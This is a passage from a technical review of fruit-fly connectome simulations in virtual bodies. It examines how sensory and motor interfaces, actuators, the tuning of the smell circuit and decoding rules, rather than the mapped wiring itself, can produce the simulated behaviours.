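A firing motor neuron moves nothing until the builder decides what its spikes do. Minnick and colleagues sort the leg motor neurons into six pools, one per leg, with 63 to 70 neurons in each. Every 50 ms they count each pool's spikes and set the length of that leg's steps:

$$A = 1 + 0.8\,\frac{c-b}{s}$$

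Here $c$ is the pool's smoothed spike count, $b$ is its usual count and $s$ is the average of $b$ over all six pools. If a pool's count exceeds $b$ by 25% of $s$, its leg takes steps 1.2 times the normal length. NeuroMechFly's oscillators still produce the steps.

This interface discards most of what the nerve cord computes. It adds the activity of motor neurons that bend a joint to that of motor neurons that straighten it, so any increase in activity lengthens the forward step. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether MDN would make the fly walk backward. Although the simulation includes the whole cord, a substitute for the cord still coordinates the legs.

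For leg reflexes, Muñoz Arias connects motor neurons to individual joints and directions. In the simplest version, each spike raises a muscle's activation $a$ by $0.4(1-a)$, and the activation decays with a time constant of 12 ms. The average activation is 0.22 when a motor neuron fires regularly at 50 spikes per second and 0.37 at 100, so doubling the rate less than doubles the force. The net torque on a joint is the difference between the torques from opposing muscles. With this interface, the simulated cord can fail to hold up the body or take a step, so success is more informative.

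### What the wiring does in a body

Muñoz Arias ran both whole-nervous-system connectomes, BANC and MaleCNS, this way and listed every engineered part. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each connectome. Extension took 54 to 81 ms in MaleCNS and 75 to 306 ms in BANC.

The legs also resisted being pushed. The test applied a small torque to the joint between femur and tibia for 200 ms. Late in the push, the joint had moved less with the motors on than with them off, by 27% in MaleCNS and 12% in BANC. Reversing the tuning of the simulated joint sensors reversed the effect, so the resistance did come from feedback. It also depended on the sensors' maximum firing rate, which Muñoz Arias set by guesswork at 200 times per second. When the limit was 100, no reflex appeared.

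The leg rhythm was harder to obtain. With spiking neurons, at most 5% of 4,320 runs showed any rhythm. With the rate model of Pugliese and colleagues, an average of 5.25 of the six leg circuits oscillated in MaleCNS and three in BANC, at 11 to 14 cycles per second. Pugliese and colleagues had reported that their three-neuron loop also oscillates when built from spiking neurons. Both results can be true, since a loop that oscillates in isolation may fail when the spiking neurons around it interfere. Still, the choice of neuron model can determine whether a nerve-cord simulation produces a walking rhythm.

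Neither connectome could make the fly stand. The body stayed at the height of a limp fly, 0.75 to 0.86 mm, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 mm when Muñoz Arias replayed a recorded standing posture. With all six legs on the ground, the fly moved 1.5 legs at a time on average and tipped over. The front legs alternated in most runs when feedback from the legs was on, but the other legs did not.

A fly's main flight muscles contract when they are stretched, so they beat the wings far faster than their motor neurons fire. Muñoz Arias modeled a muscle of this kind and drove it with motor neuron spikes. In a simulated tethered fly, the muscle produced the wingbeat rhythm itself, but the wings stopped without spikes. Descending neurons of the type DNg02 controlled the power of the wingbeat, though too abruptly. Each additional pair of these neurons widened the wing stroke by 23 to 49 degrees, compared with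 1.84 degrees in real flies.

The fly tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 ms of being released from the tether. It flew only with flybody's trained controller, which the connectome could then steer. Stimulating the descending neuron DNa04 on one side turned the fly toward that side at about 400 degrees per second. The wiring determines the direction of the turn, but the speed depends on a conversion factor that Muñoz Arias chose, 0.05 radians per second for each extra spike per second.

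Muñoz Arias notes two other 2026 preprints on similar topics. Amandeep ran both connectomes in a walking body and compared them with networks shuffled under increasingly strict constraints. Francisco Aldunate Rodríguez makes the same distinction for MaleCNS in the title, between "behaviours that emerge from the connectome, and behaviours that do not".

### Replacing the muscles

Muñoz Arias tested how accurate the simulated muscles need to be by keeping each connectome fixed and changing the actuators. The four kinds of actuator were a plain source of torque, a source that acts through a spring and damper, a pair of muscles that can only pull, and an electric motor with a gearbox. Variations in stiffness, speed and damping, along with some bodies that mixed motors with muscles, brought the total to 20 settings per connectome.

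Every actuator had to obey the same energy balance:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = P - D - \tau\omega$$

$H$ is the energy stored in the actuator, for instance in a stretched spring, $P$ is the power it draws from its supply, and $D$ is the power it loses as heat. The last term, torque times the joint's speed of rotation, is the power the actuator delivers to the leg. Checking this sum throughout the simulation ensures that no actuator creates energy from nothing, an error that faulty numerical methods can easily introduce.

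The reflex survived in all 20 settings with MaleCNS and in 19 with BANC. Muñoz Arias counted it as surviving if it reduced the joint's movement by more than 10% in the median case and in at least half of all cases. In the one setting where it failed, the joints between femur and tibia had electric motors and all the other joints had muscles. The mismatch between neighbouring joints is the likely cause, since the reflex survived when every joint had a motor.

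The score of 39 out of 40 depends partly on which settings were included. In earlier tests, stronger damping in the spring-and-damper actuator eliminated the reflex in MaleCNS. A modeler who only wants to know whether the wiring resists a push can probably use a simple actuator, as long as it doesn't respond very slowly.

Walking was far more sensitive. Neither connectome could produce walking, so the connectome supplied only the command, and NeuroMechFly's controller moved the legs through each actuator.

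| Actuator | Walking speed with BANC (mm/s) | Walking speed with MaleCNS (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain torque source | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Faster electric motor | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Standard electric motor | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Pair of muscles | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Speed depended on how quickly the actuator could respond, not on whether it resembled a muscle. The slow actuators also did about half as much work per millimetre. Simulating a fly's speed or energy use realistically therefore requires good measurements of its muscles. But this test does not show how muscles would affect a gait produced by the nerve cord, because it did not use the leg motor neurons or leg sensors.

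With a time step of 0.1 ms, a common choice for simulated flies, numerical error made the motor-driven fly appear to drift sideways. The actuator tests needed steps of 0.01 ms or less.

### Why the legs do not coordinate

Pugliese et al. and Muñoz Arias suggest several reasons why a rhythm in each leg does not produce walking. Some of these reasons have now been at least partly tested.

| Possible cause | Evidence so far |
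|---|---|
| No feedback from the legs | Muñoz Arias added feedback: the front legs alternated, but the six legs did not coordinate |
| No mechanical link between the legs | A shared body standing on the ground was not enough |
| Missing neural pathways between the legs | Including the whole nervous system was not enough |
| Synapse counts are poor measures of strength | Shuffling the counts abolished the rhythm, but no model has used measured strengths |
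| Missing electrical synapses | Tested for escape and flight, but not for walking |
| Missing neuromodulation | Not tested |
| Unrealistic body mechanics | Partly tested in flight, where reducing the body's excess damping did not make it stable |

The additions that failed may still matter, because coordination may need several of them at once. Experiments on living flies suggest that leg feedback is one of them. According to The Transmitter, Bidaye's team stimulated three types of neurons that trigger walking in headless flies on normal and slippery surfaces, in the air, and with the legs cut off halfway. The legs made walking movements in every case. But for two of the three types, DNg97 and MDN, coordinating all six legs seemed to require proprioception.

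Headless flies can walk forward, so the lack of a brain doesn't explain why a simulated nerve cord cannot. The connectome also appears to contain at least some of the necessary links between the two sides of the body, because Bidaye's team traced neurons that cross the midline and inhibit the opposite leg's circuit. Pugliese and colleagues included several neurons that connect the two sides, but the legs' movements were still not coordinated.

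The strengths of the connections are therefore a likely cause, and training offers an indirect way to examine them. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a machine-learning model that connects the nerve cord to a simulated body at the Society for Neuroscience's 2026 meeting. The team linked each of 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating the same neurons during forward walking made the simulated fly turn.

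Such a model can show that the wiring is compatible with walking. It is weaker evidence that the untrained models failed for lack of accurate synaptic strengths, since training could also compensate for missing electrical synapses or an inaccurate body. The resemblance to recordings from real flies is more interesting because it provides a check beyond whether the simulated fly walks.

### Where the two connectomes disagree

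Muñoz Arias found a feeding response, a leg reflex, power control by DNg02 and steering by DNa04 in simulations of both connectomes. Results that appear in both are less likely to come from an error in one map. Many of the other results differed between the two flies.

| Test | BANC (female) | MaleCNS (male) |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on the mouthparts | Moves the base of the proboscis | Also extends the outer part |
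| Push on a leg joint | Resists straightening only | Resists bending and straightening |
| Expanding dark disc | No take-off signal | Take-off signal in every run |
| Touch on an antenna, standing | No response | Backs away in 27 of 32 runs |
| Rotating striped drum | Steers to the right only | Steers both ways |
| Balance organs active, no flight command | Wings stop | Wings beat, with lift 1.3 times body weight |

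The table compares only one animal of each sex, so the differences could come from sex, individual variation or mapping errors. Muñoz Arias attributes BANC's one-sided drum response to missing cell-type labels in its left visual system. A similar gap may explain why BANC did not respond to the expanding disc. Minnick and colleagues could make BANC's giant fibre fire by driving the LPLC2 neurons directly, so the escape pathway does work from LPLC2 to the giant fibre.

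The last row seems to reflect a real difference between the two wiring diagrams. The halteres, or balance organs, connect to the motor neurons of the power muscles through one intermediate neuron. These excitatory routes are 4 to 20 times stronger per sensory neuron in MaleCNS than in the other diagram. Silencing three of the intermediate cell types together reduced the firing of one group of power motor neurons by 31% and stopped the wings in two of three runs. It is not known whether living male flies use this route.

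Simulations of the same connectome can produce different results. Minnick and colleagues and Muñoz Arias both simulated BANC using the neuron model of Shiu and colleagues, with the same weight per synapse. Driving the sugar sensors at 200 spikes per second made MN9 fire 1.9 times per second in the simulation by Minnick and colleagues and 20.1 times per second in the one by Muñoz Arias. In the FlyWire brain, the same stimulus makes MN9 fire about 91 times per second.

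The most likely explanation is that the two models used different lists of synapses. Minnick and colleagues used 35.7 million, including 1.4 million that connect neurons to themselves and have almost no effect. Muñoz Arias removed such self-connections and still had 41.8 million, about 22% more than Minnick and colleagues had without theirs. The signal passes through relay neurons that each have a threshold, so a modest difference in synapses at every stage can determine whether a pathway conducts well or barely at all. The two groups also selected neurons differently and may not have stimulated exactly the same sensors.

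Sugar activates MN9 in both simulations, but the two would move a proboscis differently. Under the activation rule that Muñoz Arias uses for leg muscles, 20 spikes per second would hold a muscle at about 10% of full activation, and 1.9 would hold it at about 1%. Someone who adjusts the interface until one version of the map produces a normal feeding movement may have to adjust it again for the next release.

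## Deciding what signals the sensory neurons receive

The sugar test that gave such different results in two simulations of BANC began with the same input, taste neurons firing 200 times per second. That number is not in the connectome, so the builder has to make several choices for each sense:

1. Which physical quantity in the simulated world to use, such as the angle of a joint.
2. Which neurons in the connectome should respond to it.
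3. How their firing rate should depend on it.
4. How often to update that rate.
5. What to do with sensory neurons whose organ the simulation lacks. They can stay silent, fire at a constant rate, fire at random or follow a recording from a real fly.

Eon Systems count the firing rate that a stimulus should produce among the things they set by hand.

Most of the fly models turn a firing rate $r$ into spikes by giving the neuron a spike with probability $r\,\Delta t$ in each time step $\Delta t$. At 200 spikes per second and a step of 0.1 ms, that is a 2% chance per step. The spikes come irregularly, so a neuron that averages 100 per second produces none in 22% of 15 ms intervals.

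### Angle, velocity and load in the legs

Legs are the easiest place to start because the physics engine already calculates their angles, speeds and contact forces. Muñoz Arias matched these quantities to the known types of leg sensor.

| Sensory neurons | Quantity that sets their firing rate |
|---|---|
| Claw neurons of the knee's stretch organ | Angle of the joint between femur and tibia |
| Hook neurons of the same organ | Velocity of that joint in one direction |
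| Club neurons of the same organ | Speed of that joint |
| Hair plates | How far forward the leg has swung at its base |
| Campaniform sensilla (strain sensors in the cuticle) | Contact force, up to a third of body weight |

The firing rate of each sensor type levels off at 200 spikes per second. As described earlier, this ceiling is a guess, and the leg stopped resisting a push when the ceiling was 100. The reflex may fail at 100 because, in the neuron model, it takes about 25 synapses from sensors firing at 200 spikes per second to hold a BANC neuron near its threshold, but 51 from sensors firing at 100. A pathway with 40 synapses would conduct at the higher rate but not the lower one. The claim that the fly's wiring produces this reflex therefore depends on how fast real leg sensors fire, which could be measured with recordings.

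Minnick and colleagues' interface covers only smell and vision, driving 2,968 of BANC's roughly 16,140 sensory neurons (18%). Their network receives no signals from the legs. The silent neurons include 6,017 from touch bristles and 2,115 from stretch organs. The simulated legs respond to obstacles only because NeuroMechFly's walking controller has its own rules for a stumbling or slipping leg.

### Taste, smell and the antennae

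Shiu and colleagues ran the model with sugar neurons firing at 10 to 200 spikes per second, water neurons at 20 to 260 and touch neurons in the antennae at 20 to 220, then looked for results that held over a range of rates. They usually stimulated the taste neurons on the left side only, because those neurons are more complete in the map.

A simulated fly needs a specific firing rate for its sensory neurons at each moment. Muñoz Arias lets taste neurons fire at up to 100 spikes per second while the body part that carries them touches food, which was enough to extend the proboscis in every run. But in the version of BANC that Minnick and colleagues built, the proboscis motor neuron MN9 does not respond when the mouthparts' sugar neurons fire at 100 spikes per second or less. A rate that is high enough for the fly to eat in one simulation can therefore be too low in another.

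The choice of which neurons to stimulate matters as much as the rate. Muñoz Arias found that stimulating the legs' sugar neurons never made MN9 fire in either whole-nervous-system map, although real flies extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar. The mouthparts' sugar neurons reach MN9 in two synaptic steps, while those of the legs need three or four. Over three steps, each leg neuron delivers 20 to 500 times less excitation to MN9 than one from the mouthparts. In BANC, inhibition outweighs this excitation for every leg.

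For smell, the two groups chose quite different encodings. Muñoz Arias makes each type of receptor neuron respond according to DoOR, a database of measured odour responses, so a different odour activates a different mixture of neurons. The rate rises with the concentration at each antenna and eventually levels off. Minnick and colleagues instead give every receptor neuron on one side of the head the same rate, based on the odour intensities $L$ and $R$ at the two sides:

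$$a = \frac{L-R}{(L+R)/2}, \qquad r_{\text{left}} = 120 + 80a, \qquad r_{\text{right}} = 120 - 80a$$

The software limits $a$ to the range −1 to 1. If the intensities are 11 on the left and 9 on the right, $a$ is 0.2 and the rates are 136 and 104 spikes per second. Making the odour ten times stronger on both sides leaves the rates unchanged. The rates therefore indicate which side smells more strongly, but not how strong the odour is or which odour it is.

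Even the side an odour comes from can be hard to detect. In Muñoz Arias's simulation, an odour source 15 mm away produced concentrations that differed by less than 1% between the antennae, and the simulated fly did not turn toward it with either connectome. Under the formula above, a 1% difference would give rates of 120.8 and 119.2. Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies still steer well because a separate rule calculates the turn from the odour difference without using those rates.

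Simulating touch and sound at the antennae requires more physics. Eon's "virtual dust" simply activates the antennal touch neurons, and the company's post gives no firing rate for them. Muñoz Arias models each antenna as a small rotating spring that resonates at 200 Hz and responds to wind and sound. Five groups of neurons then respond to different features of its motion. Bristles elsewhere on the head respond to contact, but their response fades during sustained contact with a time constant of 277 ms.

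A vibration at 200 Hz repeats every 5 ms, so a simulation must update its sensors more often than that to capture it. Muñoz Arias reads them every 1 ms, or five times per cycle. Eon's 15 ms interval and the 50 ms interval of Minnick and colleagues would miss the vibration, though 50 ms is adequate for an odour that changes as the fly walks. The halteres need still finer timing. They beat with the wings, and body rotation shifts when in each beat their neurons fire. An average firing rate would lose this signal, so Muñoz Arias sets the timing of individual spikes for these neurons.

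### Vision from a separate model

BANC lacks most photoreceptors, so images have to enter it further along the visual pathway. FlyWire covers the first relay behind the eye. But Shiu and colleagues note that their model does not account for neurons that signal without spikes. Many neurons in the early visual system work that way, so a network can contain the right cells and still process an image badly.

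Eon Systems and Muñoz Arias both get around this with flyvis, an existing model of the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye. Its builders took the connections among 64 visual cell types from a connectome and trained the unknown properties of the neurons on a visual task. Muñoz Arias describes the handover:

1. The software renders what the simulated compound eyes see.
2. Flyvis calculates the activity of each cell type in each column, the column being the patch of circuit that serves one point in the visual field.
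3. That activity becomes the firing rate of the neurons of the same type and column in the connectome.
4. The software removes those neurons' own inputs from the connectome, so they follow flyvis alone.

When a striped drum rotated around the simulated walking fly, the MaleCNS network turned the fly in the same direction at about 4 degrees per second. But the software had rendered the images in advance for a stationary fly, so turning did not change what the eyes saw, and the visual feedback loop stayed open. A real fly slows the stripes' motion across its eyes when it turns with the drum.

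Eon Systems calls the visual input in its fly simulation "decorative" because it hardly affects the body, so a viewer of the video cannot infer that the fly uses its eyes. Even if a simulation models the senses well, the body's behavior won't show it unless some output depends on the result.

Minnick and colleagues skip the optic lobe. They calculate how dark the upper 45% of the visual field is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply by 250 to get a firing rate, capped at 150 spikes per second. They apply this rate to 4,192 *visual projection neurons*, which carry processed signals from the optic lobe to the rest of the brain. The method is simple and works for avoiding walls, but it measures darkness rather than approach. It also gives every cell type the same rate, so a nearby wall activates the neurons that detect a looming predator as strongly as those that help a male pursue a mate.

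The table compares the encodings used in the main fly projects.

| Project | Signals fed in | How they become neural activity | Update interval | Remaining sensory neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | No simulated world | Fixed rates, tested from 10 to 260 spikes per second | None | Silent |
| Eon Systems | Taste, virtual dust, vision | Settings chosen by hand, and flyvis for vision | 15 ms | Silent |
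| Minnick and colleagues | Odour, darkness | Two fixed formulas | 50 ms | Silent, except in tests with background activity |
| Muñoz Arias | Leg position and load, taste, smell, touch, sound, wind, vision, body rotation | A separate rule for each organ, and flyvis for vision | 1 ms | Silent |
| Jin and colleagues (FlyGM) | Body state and a target path | A trained encoder that gives every sensory neuron the same 32 numbers | Each control step | None left out |

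### What silence does to the rest of the network

Leaving the remaining neurons silent adds no invented signals, but it is still an assumption about the fly, because a real fly's sense organs and brain are never completely quiet.

When a simulation stimulates only a few sensory neurons, most of the network can stay silent. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) ran the FlyWire brain on a chip designed for spiking networks and repeated the sugar experiment with about 20 input neurons. Only 0.3% of the roughly 138,000 neurons became active. The project also ran the network with background firing of 0.5 to 40 spikes per second in every neuron, but this was to measure the chip's performance rather than to make the brain more realistic.

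Inhibition has little effect in a silent network. Minnick and colleagues classify 42.5% of BANC's synapses as inhibitory. When they stimulated each region of the nervous system in turn, three parts of the central complex, which is involved in navigation, produced no response anywhere else. Most of the synapses these parts form onto other regions come from inhibitory neurons, so the lack of response could be mistaken for a lack of connections to the rest of the brain.

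The same problem reverses the fly's steering, because DNa02 has no leg activity to reduce on its own side. To see the effect on a body, the team switched off every steering rule in the interface and strongly stimulated one neuron at a time for two seconds. They repeated this with the smell receptors silent and with all of them firing at 40 or 120 spikes per second. In a real fly, each of these neurons causes a turn toward its own side.

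| Neuron stimulated | Receptors silent | Receptors at 40 per second | Receptors at 120 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left DNa01 | 219° right | 86° left | 116° left |
| Right DNa01 | 92° right | 167° right | 150° right |
| Left DNa02 | 269° right | 1° right | 16° right |
| Right DNa02 | 219° left | 47° right | 25° right |
| None | 7° left | 21° left | 7° right |

When the odour receptors were silent, three of the four neurons turned the fly the wrong way. Receptor activity corrected the direction for DNa01 on both sides, but only partly for DNa02. At 40 spikes per second the right-side DNa02 turned the fly the correct way, but at 120 neither side had an effect clearly different from no stimulation. Odour receptors have no direct role in steering, however, and any ongoing activity in the leg circuits may be enough, because it would give these neurons something to reduce.

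Minnick and colleagues also tried random background input to every neuron in the network, outside the body, with each input event strong enough to make its target spike. At two events per second, stimulating the left DNa01 lowered the leg motor drive on its own side by 1.91 spikes per second and raised it on the other side by 0.82, as steering toward the left requires. Stimulating DNa02 lowered the drive on its own side by 1.35 spikes per second on the left and 1.29 on the right. Both DNa02 reductions had the correct sign but narrowly missed the threshold the team had set in advance.

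The background weakened pathways that had worked in silence.

| Pathway | No background | 2 per second | 5 per second | 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looming detectors (LPLC2) to the giant fibre | 44.7 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| DNg12 to the front-leg motor neurons | 24.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

The numbers are the target's response in spikes per second, relative to an unstimulated network with the same background. The sugar response, already weak at 1.9, fell to 0.35 at the lowest background level, which is too low to count. At 20 events per second, only DNg12 still passed. The background presumably also activates inhibitory neurons, which suppress the targets.

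Adding noise may not improve every pathway. DNp09, which makes real flies walk forward, sped up the simulated fly when the receptors were silent and slowed it down when they were active. The slowing is not necessarily wrong, because DNp09 can also make real flies freeze. Uniform noise is also unrealistic, since real neurons differ widely in how active they are at rest. Minnick and colleagues suggest matching the background to recordings of activity across the brain of a walking fly. This would be better founded than any single rate, although a recording of a walking fly might not suit a fly that is eating or flying.

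### When the smell circuit does not switch off

Odour input can cause the opposite failure, runaway activity. In the unadjusted network of Minnick and colleagues, two thirds of the Kenyon cells (about 3,000 of 4,504) kept firing, whereas an odour activates only 5 to 10% of them in real flies. The network stayed silent if it started silent and received no input, but input of just 5 spikes per second triggered activity that then persisted.

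The team's simulated arena supplies the same five spikes per second when it contains no odour, so even simulated clean air starts the runaway activity in this network.

The loop responsible is in the antennal lobe. Receptor neurons excite *projection neurons*, which carry the signal to the Kenyon cells. The projection neurons also excite *local neurons*, which connect only within the lobe. Of these local neurons, 105 excite the projection neurons in return. If each round trip through this loop produces at least as many spikes as it started with, the activity never dies out. The excitatory local neurons have a median of 3,029 output synapses each, compared with 456 for local neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Silencing all 105 reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 2%.

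Living flies also have this loop, but their local neurons excite projection neurons largely through electrical synapses, which pass current in either direction and only while the two cells' voltages differ. The model has no electrical synapses, and it treats every chemical synapse between these cells as full-strength excitation in one direction. This simplification, which also made the giant fibre too weak to trigger a jump, makes the smell circuit too strong.

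Muñoz Arias encountered the same failure when about 7,900 BANC neurons kept themselves active after odour input. Both groups fixed it by weakening the excitatory local neurons, but by different amounts and for different reasons.

Minnick and colleagues scaled down the output of these neurons and measured the response to two test odours, each activating five types of receptor. The share of Kenyon cells that responded was 43% at half strength, 15% at a quarter and 6.1% at 0.15 of full strength. They had decided in advance to use the largest value that kept between 3 and 15% of the cells active and gave sufficiently different responses to the two odours, and so chose 0.15. This scaling fits the network to data from real flies, so the sparse response no longer counts as a prediction from the wiring.

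Muñoz Arias instead removed these neurons' chemical synapses onto other local neurons and projection neurons, reasoning that they mostly stand for electrical connections. This deletes 354,359 synapses, less than 1% of those in BANC. The method needs no tuning, but it probably removes too much, because recordings from real flies show that part of the excitation is chemical. When Minnick and colleagues reduced these neurons' output to zero, only 1.8% of the Kenyon cells responded, which was below the range they were aiming for. The two networks differ in other ways, so this figure is only a rough guide to how few Kenyon cells would respond after Muñoz Arias's deletion.

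The groups also treated the APL neuron differently. Muñoz Arias corrected its sign, which the transmitter prediction gets wrong. Minnick and colleagues left the error in place because they wanted to test the connectome as published, and they tested the correction separately. The correction alone reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%, which is still far too many. A builder who wants a realistic smell circuit should probably correct APL's sign, measure the response again, and then choose how much to weaken the local neurons.

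The runaway activity interfered with learning in another experiment, in which Minnick and colleagues trained simulated flies to avoid an odour by weakening the output synapses of active Kenyon cells whenever a simulated dopamine signal arrived. In the unrepaired network, all 20 flies trained without the odour still learned to avoid it, because their Kenyon cells were firing anyway. After the repair, all the flies trained with the odour avoided it, while all those trained without it continued to approach it.

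But the repair fixes less in the simulated arena than in the odour tests, because the arena's interface activates every receptor type at once. At 120 spikes per second, that input makes 68% of the Kenyon cells fire in the repaired network, compared with 77% in the unrepaired one. The repaired circuit switches off when the odour goes away, but it still responds far too broadly while the odour is present. Fixing that would also require changing the sensory encoding so that an odour activates only the receptor types that respond to it.

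The steering results may depend on the same fault. Minnick and colleagues stimulated DNa01 and DNa02 in the unrepaired network, where any receptor input switches on the runaway loop. That loop probably supplied some of the background activity that corrected the fly's turns. Repairing the smell circuit could remove that activity and make the steering worse, unless something else replaces it.

### Hunger, hormones and the gut

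Nearly all these models leave out hunger, hormones and other internal states or hold them fixed. Some of their effects could be simulated through the sensory neurons. Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact, while thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons, so a builder could simulate hunger by raising the firing rate that a given amount of sugar produces. Other effects depend on signals that the neuron model lacks. Silencing a cell type called Usnea reduces feeding in real flies but not in the model, probably because Usnea works through a neuropeptide. Signals from the internal organs are missing because the simulated bodies have no organs. *A gut-brain-gut interoceptive circuit loop gates sugar ingestion in Drosophila* describes sensory neurons in the oesophagus that detect sugar in swallowed food and excite the brain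 neurons that regulate eating. Bates and colleagues identified sensory neurons from the aorta and oxygen sensors in the abdomen, so a builder using BANC could deliver such signals to the right neurons, but would first have to simulate food moving through a gut or oxygen being used up.

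## Testing whether the wiring or the interface produces the behaviour

Any rule that drives a sensory neuron or reads a motor neuron can itself produce some of the simulated animal's behaviour. When a simulated fly finds food, the cause may be the mapped wiring, the body's ready-made controller, or a formula someone wrote to connect them. In 2026, one team connected the nervous system of a different species to a simulated fly body and showed how much the interface can contribute.

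### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* to flybody, one of the two standard fly bodies. Their loop has four stages:

1. The body reports 148 sensor readings, which cover its leg and body angles and how fast they are changing.
2. A fixed random mixture of those readings drives the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whatever each neuron senses in the worm.
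3. Activity spreads through the worm's network. Synapse counts set the connection strengths and transmitters set their signs, with no training.
4. A decoder, an artificial neural network, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for 42 leg actuators. The team trained it by reinforcement learning to imitate recordings of walking flies.

Brunton and colleagues used a worm connectome to drive a simulated fly body through a trained decoder. The model walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has leg motor neurons. They call the model "scientifically meaningless" and conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They argue that the decoder did all the learning and the worm connectome only supplied varied activity for it to use. They write that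 a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, as in reservoir computing, which trains only the readout of a fixed network.

*The digital sphinx* did not test that last claim. In the paper's public reviews, one reviewer asked the team to shuffle the connectome, or to replace it with a random network or a simpler system. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might be using a rhythm that the worm's wiring does produce. A third suspected that walking is an easy behaviour to produce and that visual navigation would be harder to get from a worm's connectome.

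The team reports that the worm neurons cycled because the stepping legs were driving them through the sensors. This partly answers the point about rhythm, since the model gives no sign of a crawling rhythm at work. The claim that random networks do "equally well" is more doubtful. Jin and colleagues trained networks to control the same body, and the one with random connections had about twice the orientation error of the real fly wiring when walking straight and failed completely in the fastest turn. They trained much more than a decoder, so the comparison is loose, but the claim may hold for steady walking and not for harder movements.

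The main result still holds, because one realistic walk from an absurd model is enough to show that a realistic walk does not validate a model. The missing control matters for the stronger claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing specific.

The third reviewer also asked a harder question. If the team had put a fly brain in the middle and connected the senses correctly, could they have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful? A dispute over a simulated fly that follows odours gives a fairly good idea of how they might have found out.

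### The fly that found 95% of the food

Minnick and colleagues avoided the sphinx's problem by not training any part of their simulation. Their interface between the BANC connectome and the NeuroMechFly body has one fixed rule for input and one for output. They released 20 simulated flies into nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. Each fly had 20 seconds per arena, and a source counted as reached when the fly came within 2.5 mm of it.

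The intact network reached an average of 30.25 sources, or 95%. The team also tested a rewired network, shuffling the targets of all connections while keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and each outgoing connection's sign and synapse count. This network reached 5.80 sources, or 18%. A third version had no working *mushroom body*, the brain's centre for learning about odours, which consists of the Kenyon cells and 104 output neurons. It reached 3.45 sources, and a random walk at the fly's own speed reached 2.20.

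The team also tested whether the fly was using its senses. They recorded the leg commands from each run, successful or not, then turned the fly by 30° at the start and played the same commands back in place of the network's output. The replayed flies reached 2% of an arena's sources on average, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle with their senses working.

Minnick and colleagues conclude from the difference between the intact and rewired flies that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring". What that can mean depends on the output rule.

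### What the odour rule computes

The rule starts from the odour intensities $L$ and $R$ on the two sides of the head, with mean $m$. It reads these directly from the arena and not from the network. It then shortens the steps of the legs on the side with more odour, so that the fly curves toward it. The step length on that side is multiplied by

$$k = 1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v, \qquad |e| = \tanh\left[\left(500\,\frac{L-R}{m}\right)^2\right]$$

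and the software keeps $k$ between 0.3 and 1. The only quantity here that comes from the network is $v$, the *valence*. Some output neurons of the mushroom body promote approach and others avoidance. The valence is the number of approach spikes minus the number of avoidance spikes, divided by a constant. If $v$ is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side and the fly turns away.

The factor of 500 makes the rule so sensitive that a 0.3% difference between the two sides gives $|e|$ = 0.98, almost the maximum. In effect, the simulated animal turns toward whichever side has more odour, and the valence sets how sharply.

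In the intact fly, the valence $v$ averages 1.41. The formula then gives a negative $k$, which the software raises to 0.3, so the legs on the odour side take steps 30% of their normal length. In the rewired fly, $v$ is 0.11 and $k$ is 0.91, so the steps on that side are only 9% shorter than normal and the fly hardly turns. Any valence above 0.875 produces the sharpest turn the rule allows, so a fly with a valence of 0.9 should steer toward an odour about as well as one with 1.41.

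There is also little to change the valence as the fly moves, because the input rule keeps the combined firing rate of the two sides' smell receptors constant. In each of the 180 intact runs, the mushroom body's total output averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per 50 ms step. Replacing this part of the network with the constant 1.41 would presumably produce much the same path.

Minnick and colleagues came close to testing the interface alone. In a smaller arena with three sources behind a wall, they fixed the valence at 1.44 regardless of the network's activity. Flies without a mushroom body went from reaching none of the sources to reaching all three, and the average for rewired flies rose from 0.10 to 2.55. Intact flies with the valence fixed at zero walked normally but reached none. The team writes that the rule calculates the turn and that this rescue works "without showing that the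 connectome computes the turn".

The same paper therefore makes a broad claim about wiring and gives the best reason to read that claim narrowly. The network does affect movement in other ways, since its motor neurons set the basic step length and one pair of descending neurons can influence turns away from walls. That may be why the rewired flies did not quite match the normal ones when the team fixed their valence, as their leg motor neurons still fired at only about two thirds of the normal rate.

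### The rebuild

On 25 November 2026, about a month after the original preprint, Muñoz Arias published a rebuild of this loop based on its written description. In one test that the original team had not reported, Muñoz Arias switched off the odour rule and left the network unchanged.

| Condition | Original (sources of 32) | Rebuild (sources of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 30.25 | 22.8 |
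| Rewired network | 5.80 | 6.2 |
| No mushroom body | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Intact network, odour rule off | not run | 1.9 |
| Intact network, valence fixed at 1 | not run | 23.5 |
| Rewired network, valence fixed at 1 | not run | 22.9 |
| No mushroom body, valence fixed at 1 | not run | 24.8 |

The intact fly did no better than a random walk when the odour rule was off, even though its network still produced the full valence. With the rule on and the valence fixed, the shuffled network did as well as the real one, and the fly without a mushroom body did slightly better than both.

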